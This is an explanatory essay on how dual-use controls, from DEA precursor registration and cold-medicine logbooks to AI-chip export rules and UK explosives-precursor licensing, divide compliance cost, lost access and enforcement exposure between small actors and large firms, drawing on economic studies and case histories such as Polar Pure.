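# Who bears the enforcement burden when dual-use technology controls meet small actors

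## What is a dual-use control, and what burdens does it create?

A dual-use control is a legal restriction on a good, program or technique that has both ordinary and seriously harmful uses. For example, drug companies put ephedrine in medicines, and illegal laboratories turn it into methamphetamine. The United States places ephedrine on "List I", a schedule of chemicals important to illegal drug-making, and anyone who distributes a List I chemical there must register with the federal government. The Drug Enforcement Administration's *Registration and Reregistration Fees for Controlled Substance and List I Chemical Registrants* (2020) sets the distributor's fee at $1,850 a year for each location, regardless of sales. Chemical wholesalers with fewer than five employees take in about $2.0 million a year on average, so the fee is roughly 0.09% of revenue for one of them. A company selling $500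 million of chemicals from twenty warehouses pays $37,000, or about 0.007%.

Neither firm will close because of the fee. The agency compared its fee increase with the revenue of the smallest firms in each affected industry, and the increase never exceeded 0.1% of revenue. But the fee is only the visible part of the burden. The small wholesaler must also read the rules, identify its customers, keep records and risk a bad inspection, and its owner may decide not to stock the chemical at all.

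People often claim that such controls hurt small actors (individuals, hobby groups, university labs and small firms without dedicated compliance staff) most, while incumbents (large, established companies) comply cheaply. The fee illustrates why that might be so, but the claim is still a hypothesis, and there are reasonable grounds to doubt it.

### The instruments

Export officials define dual use narrowly. *Definitions of Terms*, in the export rules of the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, limits the phrase to items with "both commercial and military or proliferation applications". Proliferation here means the spread of weapons of mass destruction and missiles. According to the same entry, the export rules also cover purely commercial items. The European Union's definition, as its law portal EUR-Lex summarises it, covers items with both civil and military uses, including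 software. Under the EU rules, an exporter can be an individual or a legal entity. Drug-making and small-scale crime fall outside the core of both definitions. A broader definition, any technology with both ordinary and seriously harmful uses, includes them and raises the same question of who bears the burden of enforcement.

A ban is the bluntest control. A licence is official permission, given either to a person or for a transaction. List I registration licenses a business at an address, which may then trade repeatedly. An export licence is usually tied to a particular deal. A company that wants to export advanced AI chips must attach the purchase order to its application, and the Bureau of Industry and Security generally licenses no more than the quantity ordered. A licence exception allows a controlled export without an individual licence if the exporter meets set conditions, which the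 Bureau's *License Exceptions* lists. The exporter doesn't have to apply but must still find out whether the conditions hold.

Other controls apply to the product or the seller. An equipment mandate builds the control into the product, as when a drone must broadcast its identity in flight. A know-your-customer (KYC) check requires the seller to establish who the buyer is and what the purchase is for. Record-keeping rules let officials reconstruct a sale later; US exporters must keep their records for five years. Export controls combine several of these measures, matching a list of items against a list of destinations. US export controls also cover re-exports between foreign countries and transfers within a single foreign country.

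### Three burdens

These instruments burden people in three ways. Compliance cost is the money and time spent obeying a rule. Lost access is otherwise lawful activity that people give up because a rule bans it, makes it too expensive or leads suppliers to turn them away. Enforcement exposure is the chance of being investigated or punished, multiplied by how much the penalty would hurt.

One of these burdens can be high while the others are low. A ban costs almost nothing to obey, and nearly all of its burden is lost access. A shopkeeper who ignores a record-keeping rule has no compliance cost and bears only exposure. Exposure also depends on how much a penalty would hurt, which differs from its dollar amount. A 1% yearly chance of a $100,000 fine has an expected cost of $1,000 a year for anybody, but the fine is a fifth of annual revenue for a firm taking in $500,000, while a firm taking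 in $500 million would hardly notice it.

Official estimates cover only the burden of compliance, and often only a small part of that. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a correction to the US rules on AI chips, estimates the paperwork at 29.4 minutes per licence application and less than a minute for keeping records. Half an hour may be enough to fill in the form, but it seems too short to include working out whether a chip needs a licence, which under the same rules can depend on processing speed, the area of the chip, the number of transistors and the market the designer had in mind. The bureau also prepared no analysis of the effect on small firms, because US law exempts export controls from the usual public-comment procedure and therefore from the duty to analyse small-business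 effects. Such figures exist for drug precursors, but nobody in government had to produce them for this chip rule.

### Who finally pays

Incidence means who finally bears a cost, as distinct from who is legally obliged to pay it. The Drug Enforcement Administration expects registrants to pay its higher fees at first and then pass some or all of the increase on to the public. How much they can pass on depends on whether their customers have good alternatives, since sellers must absorb the cost when customers could buy elsewhere.

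A duty on a seller can reach users as a higher price or as a refusal to sell. Suppose a know-your-customer (KYC) check costs a supplier $200 per new customer and its margin is 10%. The supplier earns $5,000 on a $50,000 order, which easily covers the check, but only $30 on a hobbyist's $300 order, so it does better to turn the hobbyist down. The hobbyist then bears a real burden, even though no official refused the order and no compliance cost appears in the hobbyist's accounts. This burden will usually be missing from statistics because hardly anyone records sales that did not happen.

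Governments can spare users much paperwork by applying a control at a chokepoint, a stage of the supply chain with few firms, because one control there covers many users. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of AI chips, since a small number of companies design them, fabricate them and make the most advanced machinery for printing them. But a control at a chokepoint can still burden firms further down the chain. Under the chip rules as the Bureau of Industry and Security corrected them in February 2025, the factories that make and package advanced logic chips had to presume that each one was a controlled data-centre chip. A designer with approved or authorised status could rebut the presumption by vouching for the chip's performance. Otherwise, the factory or an approved packaging firm had to attest that the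 chip stayed under a transistor limit, initially 30 billion. Although the legal duty fell on the factories, a start-up with a large design and no such status would have faced either a licence requirement on its own product or a factory that preferred other customers.

### The fixed-cost model

The best argument that small actors fare worst is a piece of arithmetic. Suppose a rule costs *F* to obey at all and *v* for each unit handled. A firm handling *q* units pays *F* + *vq* in total, so

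cost per unit = *F*/*q* + *v*

and the cost per unit falls as *q* rises. The law professor C. Steven Bradford, in *Does Size Matter?* (2004), uses a general form of this model to ask when small businesses should be exempt from regulation.

Much of *F* is the cost of learning what a rule requires, and a rule takes as long to read and interpret in a firm of five people as in a firm of five hundred. Some of it is equipment that can't be divided. Bradford gives the example of a safety agency that wants one portable toilet for every fifty workers, where a firm with one worker still needs a whole toilet. Forms, training and monitoring systems are similarly hard to scale down. Even *v* may be higher in a small firm, because a large firm can hire a full-time specialist to file reports, while a small one gives the job to a generalist, often the owner.

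Leaving *v* aside, a fixed cost of $50,000 is 10% of revenue for a firm with $500,000 in revenue and 0.01% for a firm with $500 million.

That thousandfold gap comes largely from leaving *v* out. Suppose both firms sell units at $100 each and the rule adds $2 per unit. The small firm sells 5,000 units and pays $10 + $2 = $12 on each, or 12% of revenue. The large firm sells five million and pays $2.01 on each, or about 2%. The small firm's burden is still about six times larger as a share of revenue, but the large firm pays more in total, $10.05 million against $60,000. The size of the gap therefore depends a good deal on whether a control is mostly *F*, like an equipment redesign, or mostly *v*, like a check on every sale.

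*F* is also not entirely fixed. Small firms can buy standard compliance packages from contractors who spread the development cost over many clients, although Bradford notes that the contractor's price tends to be the same for fifty employees as for a hundred. Fixed costs also rise in steps as a firm grows, so the chemical distributor with twenty warehouses pays its registration fee twenty times.

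### What the model leaves out

The model's largest omission is exemptions. Legislatures know about fixed costs and often exempt small firms or small transactions, so *F* is zero for the actors who suffer most in the model. Partial exemptions can leave midsized firms worst off, because they are too big to be exempt and too small to employ specialists. Research summarised by the Cato Institute finds that demand for compliance skills is highest among midsized US firms.

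Richard Pierce, a legal scholar whom Bradford treats as the main opponent of small-business exemptions, argues that agencies spend a disproportionate share of their enforcement effort on larger firms. If so, some small firms avoid the cost of a rule by not complying with it, and small firms are less likely to be penalized even where the penalty would hurt them more.

The formula also omits people who never start. A study of firms' costs can only count firms that exist, so it misses the would-be importer who read the regulations and did something else instead. Even *q* is hard to apply to hobbyists. Someone who builds one radio for pleasure has no revenue to divide by and bears all of *F* on a single unit.

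Then there is the harm that the control prevents. Bradford's basic case assumes that this benefit grows in proportion to size. If each unit regulated prevents harm worth *b*, the rule costs more than it is worth for any firm smaller than

*q* = *F*/(*b* − *v*)

With the figures above and *b* at $12, firms below 5,000 units, the size of the small firm, should be exempt. Pierce objects that small firms cause more than their share of the harm. Bradford replies that some exemption still makes sense, because the cost of regulating a firm never drops below *F*, while the benefit shrinks towards zero as firms get smaller.

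The reply is convincing for the sort of regulation Bradford had in mind, such as minimum wages and smokestack rules. It is much weaker for dual-use technology, where one small purchase may be enough to do serious damage, so the benefit of regulating it may not be close to zero. Worse, a determined buyer could use an exemption for small orders to avoid the control by splitting up a large one. Bradford's own conclusion is more guarded than the algebra, because an exemption may or may not be efficient in a given case once the costs of running it are counted.

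A rule is "proportionate" here if it imposes no more burden on each class of actor than that class's share of the risk justifies. A rule that costs a small firm a higher percentage of revenue than a large one may still be proportionate, depending on what could go wrong at the small firm.

### What evidence would settle it

The claim that small actors fare worst combines two questions. The first is whether an identical rule, applied identically, burdens small actors more than large ones. Exemptions undermine most attempts to measure this, and Bradford calls such comparisons virtually meaningless because the large and small firms in them are obeying different rules. The second is whether a control as it actually operates, exemptions included, leaves small actors worse off than incumbents. The second question is more useful for anyone designing a control.

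Several findings would support the claim that dual-use controls burden small actors more heavily than large ones. Compliance might take a larger share of small actors' money or time, even after accounting for any relief they receive. Fewer small firms or hobbyists might enter a field after a rule takes effect, while entry into a comparable field without the rule does not fall. Suppliers might start refusing small orders. Penalties might end small offenders' livelihoods but only reduce large offenders' profits for a quarter.

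The claim would be much weaker if exemptions removed most small actors from a rule's reach, if incumbents paid for the expensive changes and could not pass the cost on, or if small users kept their access at about the same price and investigators spent their time on large companies. It is also quite possible that incumbents pay most of the compliance cost while small actors lose most of the access. A single total would hide that split, so this section keeps the three burdens separate.

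### Compute and its measures

Some controls on AI are based on compute, the computing power used to train or run AI systems. Developers measure the size of a training run in total FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one arithmetic operation on a computer. A threshold is a number above which a duty applies, such as a quantity of a chemical, the weight of a drone, or an amount of computation. Sastry and colleagues report that a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold for AI models at 10^26 operations. They also recommend that governments exclude small-scale computing from such controls entirely.

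Chips have a speed, not a total. The US export rules measure it as total processing performance (TPP), which the Bureau of Industry and Security defines as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The 2 is there because each step counts as two operations, and the bit length is the size of the numbers going in. A chip that performs 150 trillion such steps a second on 16-bit numbers scores 2 × 150 × 16 = 4,800, which is one of the thresholds in the rules. Adding up the chips gives the figure for a cluster, so a thousand of them come to 4.8 million.

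At full speed, one such chip performs 3 × 10^14 operations a second and would need more than 10,000 years to reach 10^26. Ten thousand of them would take about thirteen months. A hobbyist with a single card is therefore far below a threshold on training runs, but may still be subject to an export rule that applies to individual chips.

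## Do compliance costs fall hardest on the smallest firms?

Compliance costs do not appear to fall hardest on the smallest US firms in general, if cost is measured as the share of a firm's wages spent on compliance. Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) found in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* that this share peaks in firms with around 500 employees, where it is about 47% higher than in the smallest firms and 18% higher than in the largest. This inverted U contradicts the fixed-cost model, which predicts that the share falls steadily as firms get larger. Other economists who have studied how small firms fare as rules multiply are more pessimistic.

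### From job descriptions to a cost

Data on what individual firms spend on compliance are scarce, so Trebbi and colleagues estimated it from the work employees do. They started with O*NET, a US database that describes each occupation in about 22 one-sentence tasks. They searched all 19,636 tasks for words such as "regulation", "statutes" and "ordinances", then read the matches and removed false ones, such as "codes" in the programming sense. They gave each of the remaining 829 tasks a weight between 0 and 1, with less weight for tasks that had several purposes or were less clearly about government rules.

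Averaging these weights over all the tasks in an occupation, with important tasks counting for more, gives the fraction of the job that consists of compliance. Compliance officers have the highest fraction, at only 34.3%, because O*NET also lists tasks such as maintaining equipment for them. The researchers then matched the fractions to a Bureau of Labor Statistics survey of jobs and wages for 2002 to 2014, which covers about 1.2 million workplaces in each three-year cycle. For a firm with several occupations *j*,

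compliance share = Σ(fraction*ⱼ* × workers*ⱼ* × wage*ⱼ*) / Σ(workers*ⱼ* × wage*ⱼ*)

Suppose a firm employs one compliance officer at $80,000 and nine machinists at $50,000 whose jobs include no regulatory tasks. The share of its wages spent on compliance is 0.343 × $80,000 / $530,000, or about 5.2%. That would be unusually high, since the average firm spends 1.34% by the strictest version of the measure and 3.33% by a broad version that includes tax work.

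The measure responds to changes in regulation. It rose among credit-card issuers after Congress restricted card fees in 2009. In oil and gas extraction, it fell after a deregulating law in 2005 and rose again after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill led to new rules.

The inverted U also remains when Trebbi and colleagues compare firms within the same industry and state, follow the same firm over time, add the cost of equipment, or look only at firms with a single workplace. But it is less pronounced in manufacturing than in finance or retail, which matters because many dual-use controls fall on manufacturers. The differences are also modest. Firms of around 500 employees spend a share of their wage bill on compliance that is 0.57 percentage points higher than the smallest firms' share, or about $250 a year per employee at the sample's average wage.

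### Why the share rises and then falls

Trebbi and colleagues considered three explanations for the curve: fixed costs, rules tiered by size, and uneven enforcement. Fixed costs can explain why the share falls above 500 employees. Larger firms can afford specialists, who handle compliance more efficiently. Specialists' share of compliance spending almost triples between firms with 50 employees and firms with 5,000.

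Fixed costs can't explain why the share rises up to that point. Tiered rules could, because they exempt small firms from many duties and add duties as firms grow. Uneven enforcement could too, since a small firm that never sees an inspector has less reason to spend money on compliance. Unlike an exempt firm, though, a firm that inspectors overlook is still bound by the rules and may one day pay a penalty.

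To tell tiering from enforcement, the researchers used changes at twelve federal agencies. They measured changes in requirements by the compliance hours that each agency told the White House its new and retired rules would add or remove over three years, and changes in enforcement by the agency's number of full-time regulatory staff. Industries differ in their exposure to each agency, so a hiring round at one affects some firms much more than others. For each compliance task, the researchers then checked whether firms' spending responded more to new requirements or to new enforcement staff. They classed 49% of the tasks as sensitive to requirements and 16% as sensitive to enforcement, and split the remaining 35% evenly between the two.

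Compliance spending differs by 0.57 percentage points between the smallest firms and those with around 500 employees, and tasks sensitive to requirements account for 0.55 points (97%) of that gap. Spending on tasks sensitive to enforcement hardly varies with firm size. Even with enforcement held constant, new requirements also raise compliance spending less in small firms than in medium and large ones, which is consistent with many new rules exempting small firms.

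This is good evidence for tiering, but the 97% includes more than the effect of exemptions. The same group of tasks also accounts for essentially all of the fall in spending between midsized and very large firms, which reflects economies of scale. The result on enforcement is harder to interpret, because agency headcount and compliance spending don't show which firms are visited or fined. The study neither supports nor refutes Pierce's claim that agencies concentrate on larger firms.

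### What payroll data leave out

Several costs missing from the measure probably weigh more on small firms. One is the cost of learning the rules and setting up a system to follow them, which Trebbi and colleagues do not measure separately. *Why Longer Regulations Aren't Necessarily More Complex* (HEC Paris, 2026) hints at how this cost varies with size. It reports that in banking, large lenders struggle with the volume of rules, while smaller banks have more trouble with concepts and definitions.

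The wage data also omit outside lawyers and consultants. Trebbi and colleagues consider this a minor gap because, in industry surveys, outside advisers account for 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing. That seems fair for the average firm, but much less so for one too small to keep a lawyer on staff. A ten-person company that sends all its compliance work to a consultant will look almost unregulated in the wage data, as will a company whose owner fills in the forms unpaid.

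Estimates of compliance costs as a share of payroll are least reliable for the smallest firms. They leave out people who have no payroll, such as hobbyists, independent researchers and founders who gave up before opening. A low share can also mean that a firm is exempt, is breaking the rules, or has abandoned the regulated activity. For example, a shop that stops stocking a controlled chemical would appear to have very low compliance costs.

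### Do small firms lose ground as rules multiply?

Another approach is to look at how firms fare after regulation increases, rather than at what they spend on staff. Singla (2023) did this in *Regulatory Costs and Market Power*, using US agencies' own estimates of what their rules cost. Of roughly 3,000 major federal rules issued between 1970 and 2018, about 400 had an exact annual figure. Singla trained a language model on those to extract costs from the rest, and used another model to match rules to industries. The rules mostly concern matters such as pollution, transport and workplace safety.

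Singla then compared small and large workplaces in the same industry, state and year. When regulatory costs double, the number of small workplaces falls by 1.4% and employment in them by 1.5%. The number of large workplaces rises by 1.2% and employment in them by 1.4%. A finer breakdown for the years after 1996 shows losses below 100 employees and gains above 1,000, with no clear effect in between. Rules that agencies proposed but never adopted had no effect on industry concentration. This strengthens the case that the adopted rules caused the shift, rather than merely arriving in industries that were already consolidating.

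The results for sales and profits come only from companies listed on the stock market, and even a listed company with 400 employees is very different from a shopkeeper or a hobby group. When regulatory costs double, the gap in sales between listed firms with fewer than 500 employees and those with 10,000 or more widens by about 12%. Profit rates rise by 1.2 percentage points in the top tenth of firms by sales and stay the same in the bottom half. Singla writes in the abstract that profitability falls at small firms, but in these estimates it falls only relative to large firms.

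Singla also puts the average regulatory cost at $9,093 per employee for small firms and $5,246 for large ones. These figures depend heavily on the assumption that all compliance costs are fixed, which weakens them as evidence that small firms pay more. Singla divides the total cost of each rule equally among the workplaces it covers, leaving out small ones if the agency reported that the rule would not affect them. A factory with 20 workers and a factory with 2,000 are therefore assigned the same cost, which makes the cost per worker a hundred times higher in the small one. The employment results depend less on this assumption because they concern what happened to firms of each size afterwards.

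Chambers, McLaughlin and Richards (2018), in *Regulation, Entrepreneurship, and Firm Size*, reached a similar conclusion about the number of firms. They worked with the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, and used its RegData database. RegData counts restrictive words such as "shall" and "must" in federal regulations and estimates which industries each regulation affects. Between 1998 and 2015, a 10% increase in an industry's restrictions was associated with a fall of about 0.4% in the number of firms with fewer than 500 employees, and nearly 0.6% in the number with fewer than five. The number of larger firms did not change significantly. However, after two consecutive years of above-average growth in rules, employment shrank in firms of every size.

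The Mercatus evidence is weaker than Singla's. Its word count treats every "must" as equally costly and ignores waivers for small firms, although Chambers and colleagues fairly point out that a firm may have to spend money to find out whether it qualifies for one. Trebbi and colleagues found that RegData's measure of regulation rose for oil and gas extraction after a 2005 law deregulated it. Chambers and colleagues also adjusted for the business cycle with unemployment and output figures instead of estimating a separate effect for each year. Anything else that hurt small firms across the economy while regulation was growing could therefore distort their result, and their period includes the 2008 financial crisis.

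Goldschlag and Tabarrok also used RegData in *Regulation and Firm Dynamics* but reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They found that federal regulation had little or no effect on the long decline in US business dynamism, the rate at which firms open, grow, shrink and close.

### Why the studies disagree

Researchers disagree partly because they measure different outcomes. *Regulation, Entrepreneurship, and Dynamism* notes that some find a negative association when they count new firms and jobs, while others find none using the standard measures of dynamism. Singla suggests that averaging across firms also contributes to the disagreement. If small firms shrink while large ones grow, total industry employment may barely change, and an industry-level study will find no effect.

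Singla's findings differ from those of Trebbi and colleagues for a different reason. Trebbi and colleagues measured what existing firms spend on staff to comply with federal, state and local rules, after all exemptions. Singla studied what happens when a set of federal rules becomes more expensive, and much of that expense is machinery. A small firm can spend little on compliance in most years but close when a rule requires costly equipment, and it then drops out of the wage survey. The two studies also differ on the total burden. Singla estimates that annual regulatory costs rose by about $1 trillion between 1970 and 2018, while the highest estimate by Trebbi and colleagues, for 2014, is $289 billion.

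Perhaps the best way to reconcile these findings is that exemptions keep routine compliance cheap for most small firms, while the rules that do reach small firms hurt them more. Large firms act as if they believe something like this. Singla found that large firms commenting publicly on a proposed rule opposed it about 65% of the time when it would spare small firms and supported it 81% of the time when it would bind small firms too. Firms choose which proposals to comment on, so these percentages may not reflect their views of regulation in general. Still, the pattern is hard to explain if large firms expect to bear most of the cost.

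### Staying at 49 employees

Exempting small firms can discourage them from growing, because they lose the exemption when they pass the size limit. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) examines this effect using data on French firms from 1995 to 2007. In France, a firm that reached 50 employees had to create a works council and a health and safety committee, report detailed information on its staff to the labour ministry, and take on several other duties. Far more manufacturers had 49 employees than 50.

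Their model starts with managers of differing ability. A manager of ability *α* with *n* workers produces *αf*(*n*), where each extra worker adds less than the one before because the manager's attention is limited. If the wage is *w*, the firm's profit is

*αf*(*n*) − *wn* with 49 workers or fewer

*αf*(*n*) − *τwn* − *F* with 50 or more

Here *τ* is a multiplier on the cost of labour and *F* is a fixed cost. A very able manager would run a firm large enough to make the duties worth accepting. A slightly less able manager who would otherwise employ perhaps 55 people earns more by stopping at 49.

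Garicano and colleagues estimated the cost of the duties from the excess of firms with just under 50 workers, the shortage just above that size, and the fact that there were fewer larger firms than the usual pattern of firm sizes would imply. They put the cost at the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. In their estimates, costs that grew with the number of workers mattered more than fixed costs, which goes against the fixed-cost model.

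Small firms gained the most. The duties led larger firms to hire fewer workers, which pushed wages down, and small firms could then hire at the lower wage without taking on the duties. Workers lost the most, and large firms lost somewhat less. Garicano and colleagues estimate the total loss at 3.4% of GDP given how slowly French wages adjust, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. These estimates depend heavily on the model, but the pile-up of firms at 49 workers is clear in the raw counts.

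A similar problem may exist in the United States. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Public Interest Comment on Laws and Regulations That Raise Barriers to Competition* (2025) cites research showing that US public companies cluster around the market values at which extra rules apply. It also uses the inverted U to argue that small firms lose their exemptions before they are large enough to comply cheaply, and recommends withdrawing relief more gradually as firms grow.

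### What to expect of technology controls

If exemptions produce the rising half of the inverted U, that half should disappear when a control applies to everyone regardless of size. Fixed costs would then make up most of the burden, and the smallest firms would pay the largest share of their revenue. The registration fee for chemical distributors applies regardless of size, and export rules could have the same effect where they require the same paperwork from an individual and a multinational. Under a control with a size cutoff, firms below the cutoff should face little cost, some firms should limit their growth to stay below it, and, if fixed costs are large, firms just above it should bear the heaviest burden.

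The number of employees may be a poor guide to which pattern applies. Duties under French labour law depend on the number of workers, but duties under technology controls more often depend on the quantity of a chemical, the weight of a drone or the speed of a chip. A ten-person company can easily handle enough of a controlled product to face every duty that a large one does. There is no reason to expect its burden to resemble that of the average ten-person firm, which in the US data is more likely to be a restaurant or a dental practice than an exporter of sensitive equipment.

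Most of this evidence concerns compliance cost alone. None of these researchers measured the harm the rules prevented, so their results can't show whether a burden was proportionate. They also didn't measure how badly penalties hurt firms of different sizes, or how often suppliers turned small customers away.

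## Who paid for controls on drug and explosives precursors?

Pharmacy chains reported the largest costs from US controls on cold medicines, while small sellers and hobbyists seem to have lost more access and faced some of the harshest enforcement. The evidence about them comes mostly from individual cases, so it doesn't show how common these problems were. Precursors are chemicals that people can turn into something more dangerous, such as an illegal drug or a bomb. But controls on them affect ordinary shops, which payroll data describe poorly.

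### Cold medicine behind the counter

Many cold remedies contain pseudoephedrine, a decongestant that illegal laboratories use, like ephedrine, to make methamphetamine. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 US states restricted shop sales of medicines containing either one. Congress then passed the Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act, whose retail rules took effect in April and September 2006. The act limits how much one person may buy in a day and in 30 days. Most of the earlier state laws set these limits at 3.6 grams and 9 grams, as Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013) report in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*

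The act also changed how shops sell these medicines. A final rule from the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) (Federal Register, 2020) reviews the sellers' duties and the complaints about them. Sellers must keep the product behind the counter, check the customer's identification and record the sale in a logbook, which the customer signs. They must also keep the logbook for two years, train every employee who hands over the medicine or takes payment for it, and certify to the DEA that they comply.

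One pharmacy chain told the DEA that it had spent $2.4 million on moving products, changing signs, training workers and printing logs. Another commenter estimated the cost at about $2.26 million for a large pharmacy chain and almost $600,000 for a medium-sized one. The DEA replied that these figures were generalized and that nobody knew the actual costs. Even if the figures are right, the cost per store is modest, at about $450 for a chain that spends $2.26 million across 5,000 stores.

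No one gave the DEA a comparable figure for convenience stores, but several comments suggest why their cost per store might be higher. A pharmacy already has a staffed counter with shelves behind it. A convenience store has less space behind the counter, and in many states it must already keep cigarettes and lottery tickets there. One trade association put staff turnover at about 130% a year. At that rate, a store with four clerks would have to train about five new ones each year.

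Chains also have an administrative advantage. A chain may certify all its stores in one batch. When an association asked to do the same for small rural stores, the DEA refused, because each seller is liable for false statements in its own certification. The DEA also charges sellers such as corner shops a small certification fee of $21, but waives it for pharmacies, including chains, that already hold a DEA registration. The DEA acknowledged the effect on small businesses but said that the act gave it no discretion to apply different rules to them. Small sellers therefore did not get the exemptions that ordinarily keep compliance costs low for small US firms.

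The DEA still concluded that the rule would not have a significant economic impact on small firms, citing trade reports that sales of cold medicines had kept growing. Those reports make it unlikely that the rule seriously harmed retailers as a group, but they don't rule out harm to small shops, which could have stopped stocking the product even as total sales grew.

According to newspaper reports cited by Dobkin and colleagues, Walmart, Walgreens, CVS and several other chains planned to impose the restrictions nationwide by around August 2005, when only some states required them. A chain operating across many states may well have found a single policy easier to run than one that varied by state, whereas a shop in a state with no such law had no similar reason to start early.

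### Operation Meth Merchant

A few shopkeepers faced prosecution, which could be a far heavier burden than keeping a logbook. In 2005, police arrested convenience store owners and clerks in northwest Georgia in a sting called Operation Meth Merchant. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) defended three store owners and workers of Indian descent whom police had arrested for selling common household items that can be used to make methamphetamine.

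In April 2006 the ACLU (2006) asked a federal court to dismiss all the remaining charges. It argued that the investigation had unlawfully targeted South Asian owners and clerks because of their race and national origin, while ignoring other sellers. Such claims are hard to win in the United States because defendants must show that prosecutors did not charge people of another race in a similar position. The filing is a defence argument and does not show that a court found bias.

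A conviction can send the owner of a family's only shop to prison and take away the family's income, while a chain whose clerk makes the same sale can replace the clerk and stay open. It is unclear from the sting whether small shops were also more likely than chains to be punished. If the ACLU was right, the likelihood also varied among small shops, depending on who owned them.

### Polar Pure

Polar Pure was a small bottle of iodine crystals that campers used to disinfect water. Bob Wallace, a retired metallurgist, and his partner Marjorie Ottenberg began selling it in 1983 and packed it by hand in a garage in Saratoga, California. According to HeraldNet's *Federal agents say 88-year-old man’s invention is being used by meth labs* (2011), the business brought in about $100,000 a year at its height.

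Until 2007, iodine sellers didn't have to register with the DEA, and federal law let them sell a buyer up to 0.4 kilograms a month without recording it. A DEA rule in the Federal Register (2007) cut that threshold to zero because traffickers had been buying iodine in amounts below it. Anyone distributing iodine crystals, including shops, now had to register, pass an investigation and record every sale. A camping store therefore needed its own registration to stock a $6.50 bottle.

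Wallace said he faced a $1,200 fee, federal and state permits, and a duty to identify his buyers and report suspicious ones. The fee was about 1.2% of his best year's revenue. He ignored the fee and suggested the government charge about $10 instead. He said a customer list would contain only wholesalers and camping store managers.

Wallace's business survived the fee, but in May 2011 his iodine distributor in Oklahoma told him it could no longer supply him after a warning from the DEA. California's justice department refused him a state permit and wanted a solid security system, among other things. Wallace sent a photograph of his dog on the porch. His lawyer later promised real improvements, and Wallace appealed.

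Officials had evidence that criminals used Polar Pure. The DEA reported that its agents had found it in a methamphetamine laboratory in Tennessee, and a state narcotics commander described buyers who emptied camping stores' shelves of it. A DEA spokeswoman told HeraldNet that if Wallace was out of business, he had perhaps become part of methamphetamine's "collateral damage", and she blamed the criminals rather than the regulations.

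The DEA did make exceptions for other small users of iodine. Of the thirteen parties that commented on its proposal, twelve were worried about iodine products that people take as dietary supplements, so the DEA exempted single one-ounce bottles of the solution that most of them used. The thirteenth was a manufacturer of injectable products and medical delivery systems. The DEA knew of two iodine water purifiers on the market and stated that the rule would cover them, but no commenter defended them.

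An exempt bottle held 1.5 grams of iodine and a bottle of Polar Pure held about 7 grams, which was a reason to treat the products differently. Still, an exemption for one bottle per customer might have worked for Polar Pure too, and a maker with a trade association or a regulatory lawyer would have been more likely to ask for it in time.

Polar Pure was back on sale by January 2015, according to the outdoors blogger Boylan (2015) in *Polar Pure available again… and why that might not really matter*.

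### Banning or licensing explosives precursors

European governments faced a similar choice over chemicals that people can use in homemade bombs. Many also have ordinary uses in homes, swimming pools, model engines and amateur fireworks. A 2013 EU regulation banned sales of seven such chemicals to the public above set concentrations. Member states could relax the ban by letting people buy some of them with a licence or if they registered their details at the till. Sellers also had to report suspicious purchases of these seven chemicals and eight others.

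The EU replaced this regulation in 2019 with a stricter one, which has applied since February 2021. The new regulation ended the option of registration, so a member state must now either ban public sales of a restricted chemical or, where the regulation permits, license the buyers. Canada sorts explosives precursors into three tiers and places the heaviest duties on sellers of the most dangerous ones.

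The UK, then an EU member, compared the options twice. The Home Office, its interior ministry, published initial estimates for consultation in *EU Regulation on the Marketing and Use of Explosives Precursors* (2013) and final estimates in a 2014 assessment of the same name. Both give costs over ten years.

| Option | 2013 estimate | 2014 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ban public sales | £41.3 million | £11.4 million |
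| License buyers | £49.3 million | £20.7 million |
| Register some buyers, ban or license the rest | £50.8 million | £20.3 million |

Much of the fall between the two years came from a lower guess at the cost of staff training. The Home Office first put that cost at £2.6 million to £6.1 million a year and later at £0.7 million to £1.1 million. It also had to guess how many shops sold the chemicals, so the totals are rough.

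The ban is the cheapest option in both years because the estimates leave out its main cost. They include the time shops would spend checking products and informing customers, but not the profit shops would lose or the effect on people who could no longer buy the chemicals. The Home Office called these omitted effects the ban's most significant cost and chose licensing, although licensing looked almost twice as expensive in its final figures.

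Its numbers do allow a rough test of that choice. Licensing costs £9.3 million more than a ban over the ten years, and £8.5 million of that is for the time 1,300 specialist retailers would spend checking licences. The Home Office put this time at £757 a year for each retailer, which corresponds to 15 minutes a day, six days a week, at £9.70 an hour. The £9.3 million comes to about £7,150 per retailer, so a ban is cheaper only if the average retailer and its customers together would lose less than that over the ten years. A shop that earns £1,000 a year on these chemicals would lose more by itself, so the Home Office was probably right.

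The estimates don't show how the cost of licensing varies with shop size, because the Home Office could not separate retailers by size. If the cost is £757 for every shop, that is about 0.8% of revenue for a hobby shop that takes in £100,000 a year, and less than 0.01% for a retailer that takes in £10 million. A shop that sells the chemicals only a few times a month would presumably spend much less time on checks.

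Home users mostly preferred licensing too. Some told the Home Office that a ban would be disastrous for their hobbies because they had no substitute for the chemicals. Of those who answered the question, 77% said they would keep buying with a licence, and respondents generally wanted it to cost less than £40. This evidence is thin because the consultation drew only 45 responses, including those from businesses. The Home Office also accepted that a licence might cost too much for the few hobbyists who buy very little.

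### When suppliers turn private buyers away

Sellers may refuse a customer who has a licence. The Home Office's guidance for UK sellers, *Supplying explosives precursors and poisons* (updated August 2024), describes the current rules. A member of the public must show a licence and photo identification. The seller must compare the two, check that the licence covers the substance, strength and volume, and record the sale on the back of the licence. A seller who supplies someone without first checking for a licence can go to prison for up to two years. The guidance lists no penalty for refusing a sale.

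A cautious shop will therefore refuse in doubtful cases, as the guidance recommends. The guidance's warning signs include customers who aren't the shop's regular type, don't know the handling instructions or insist on paying in cash. A beginner in a hobby can show the same signs as a bomb-maker.

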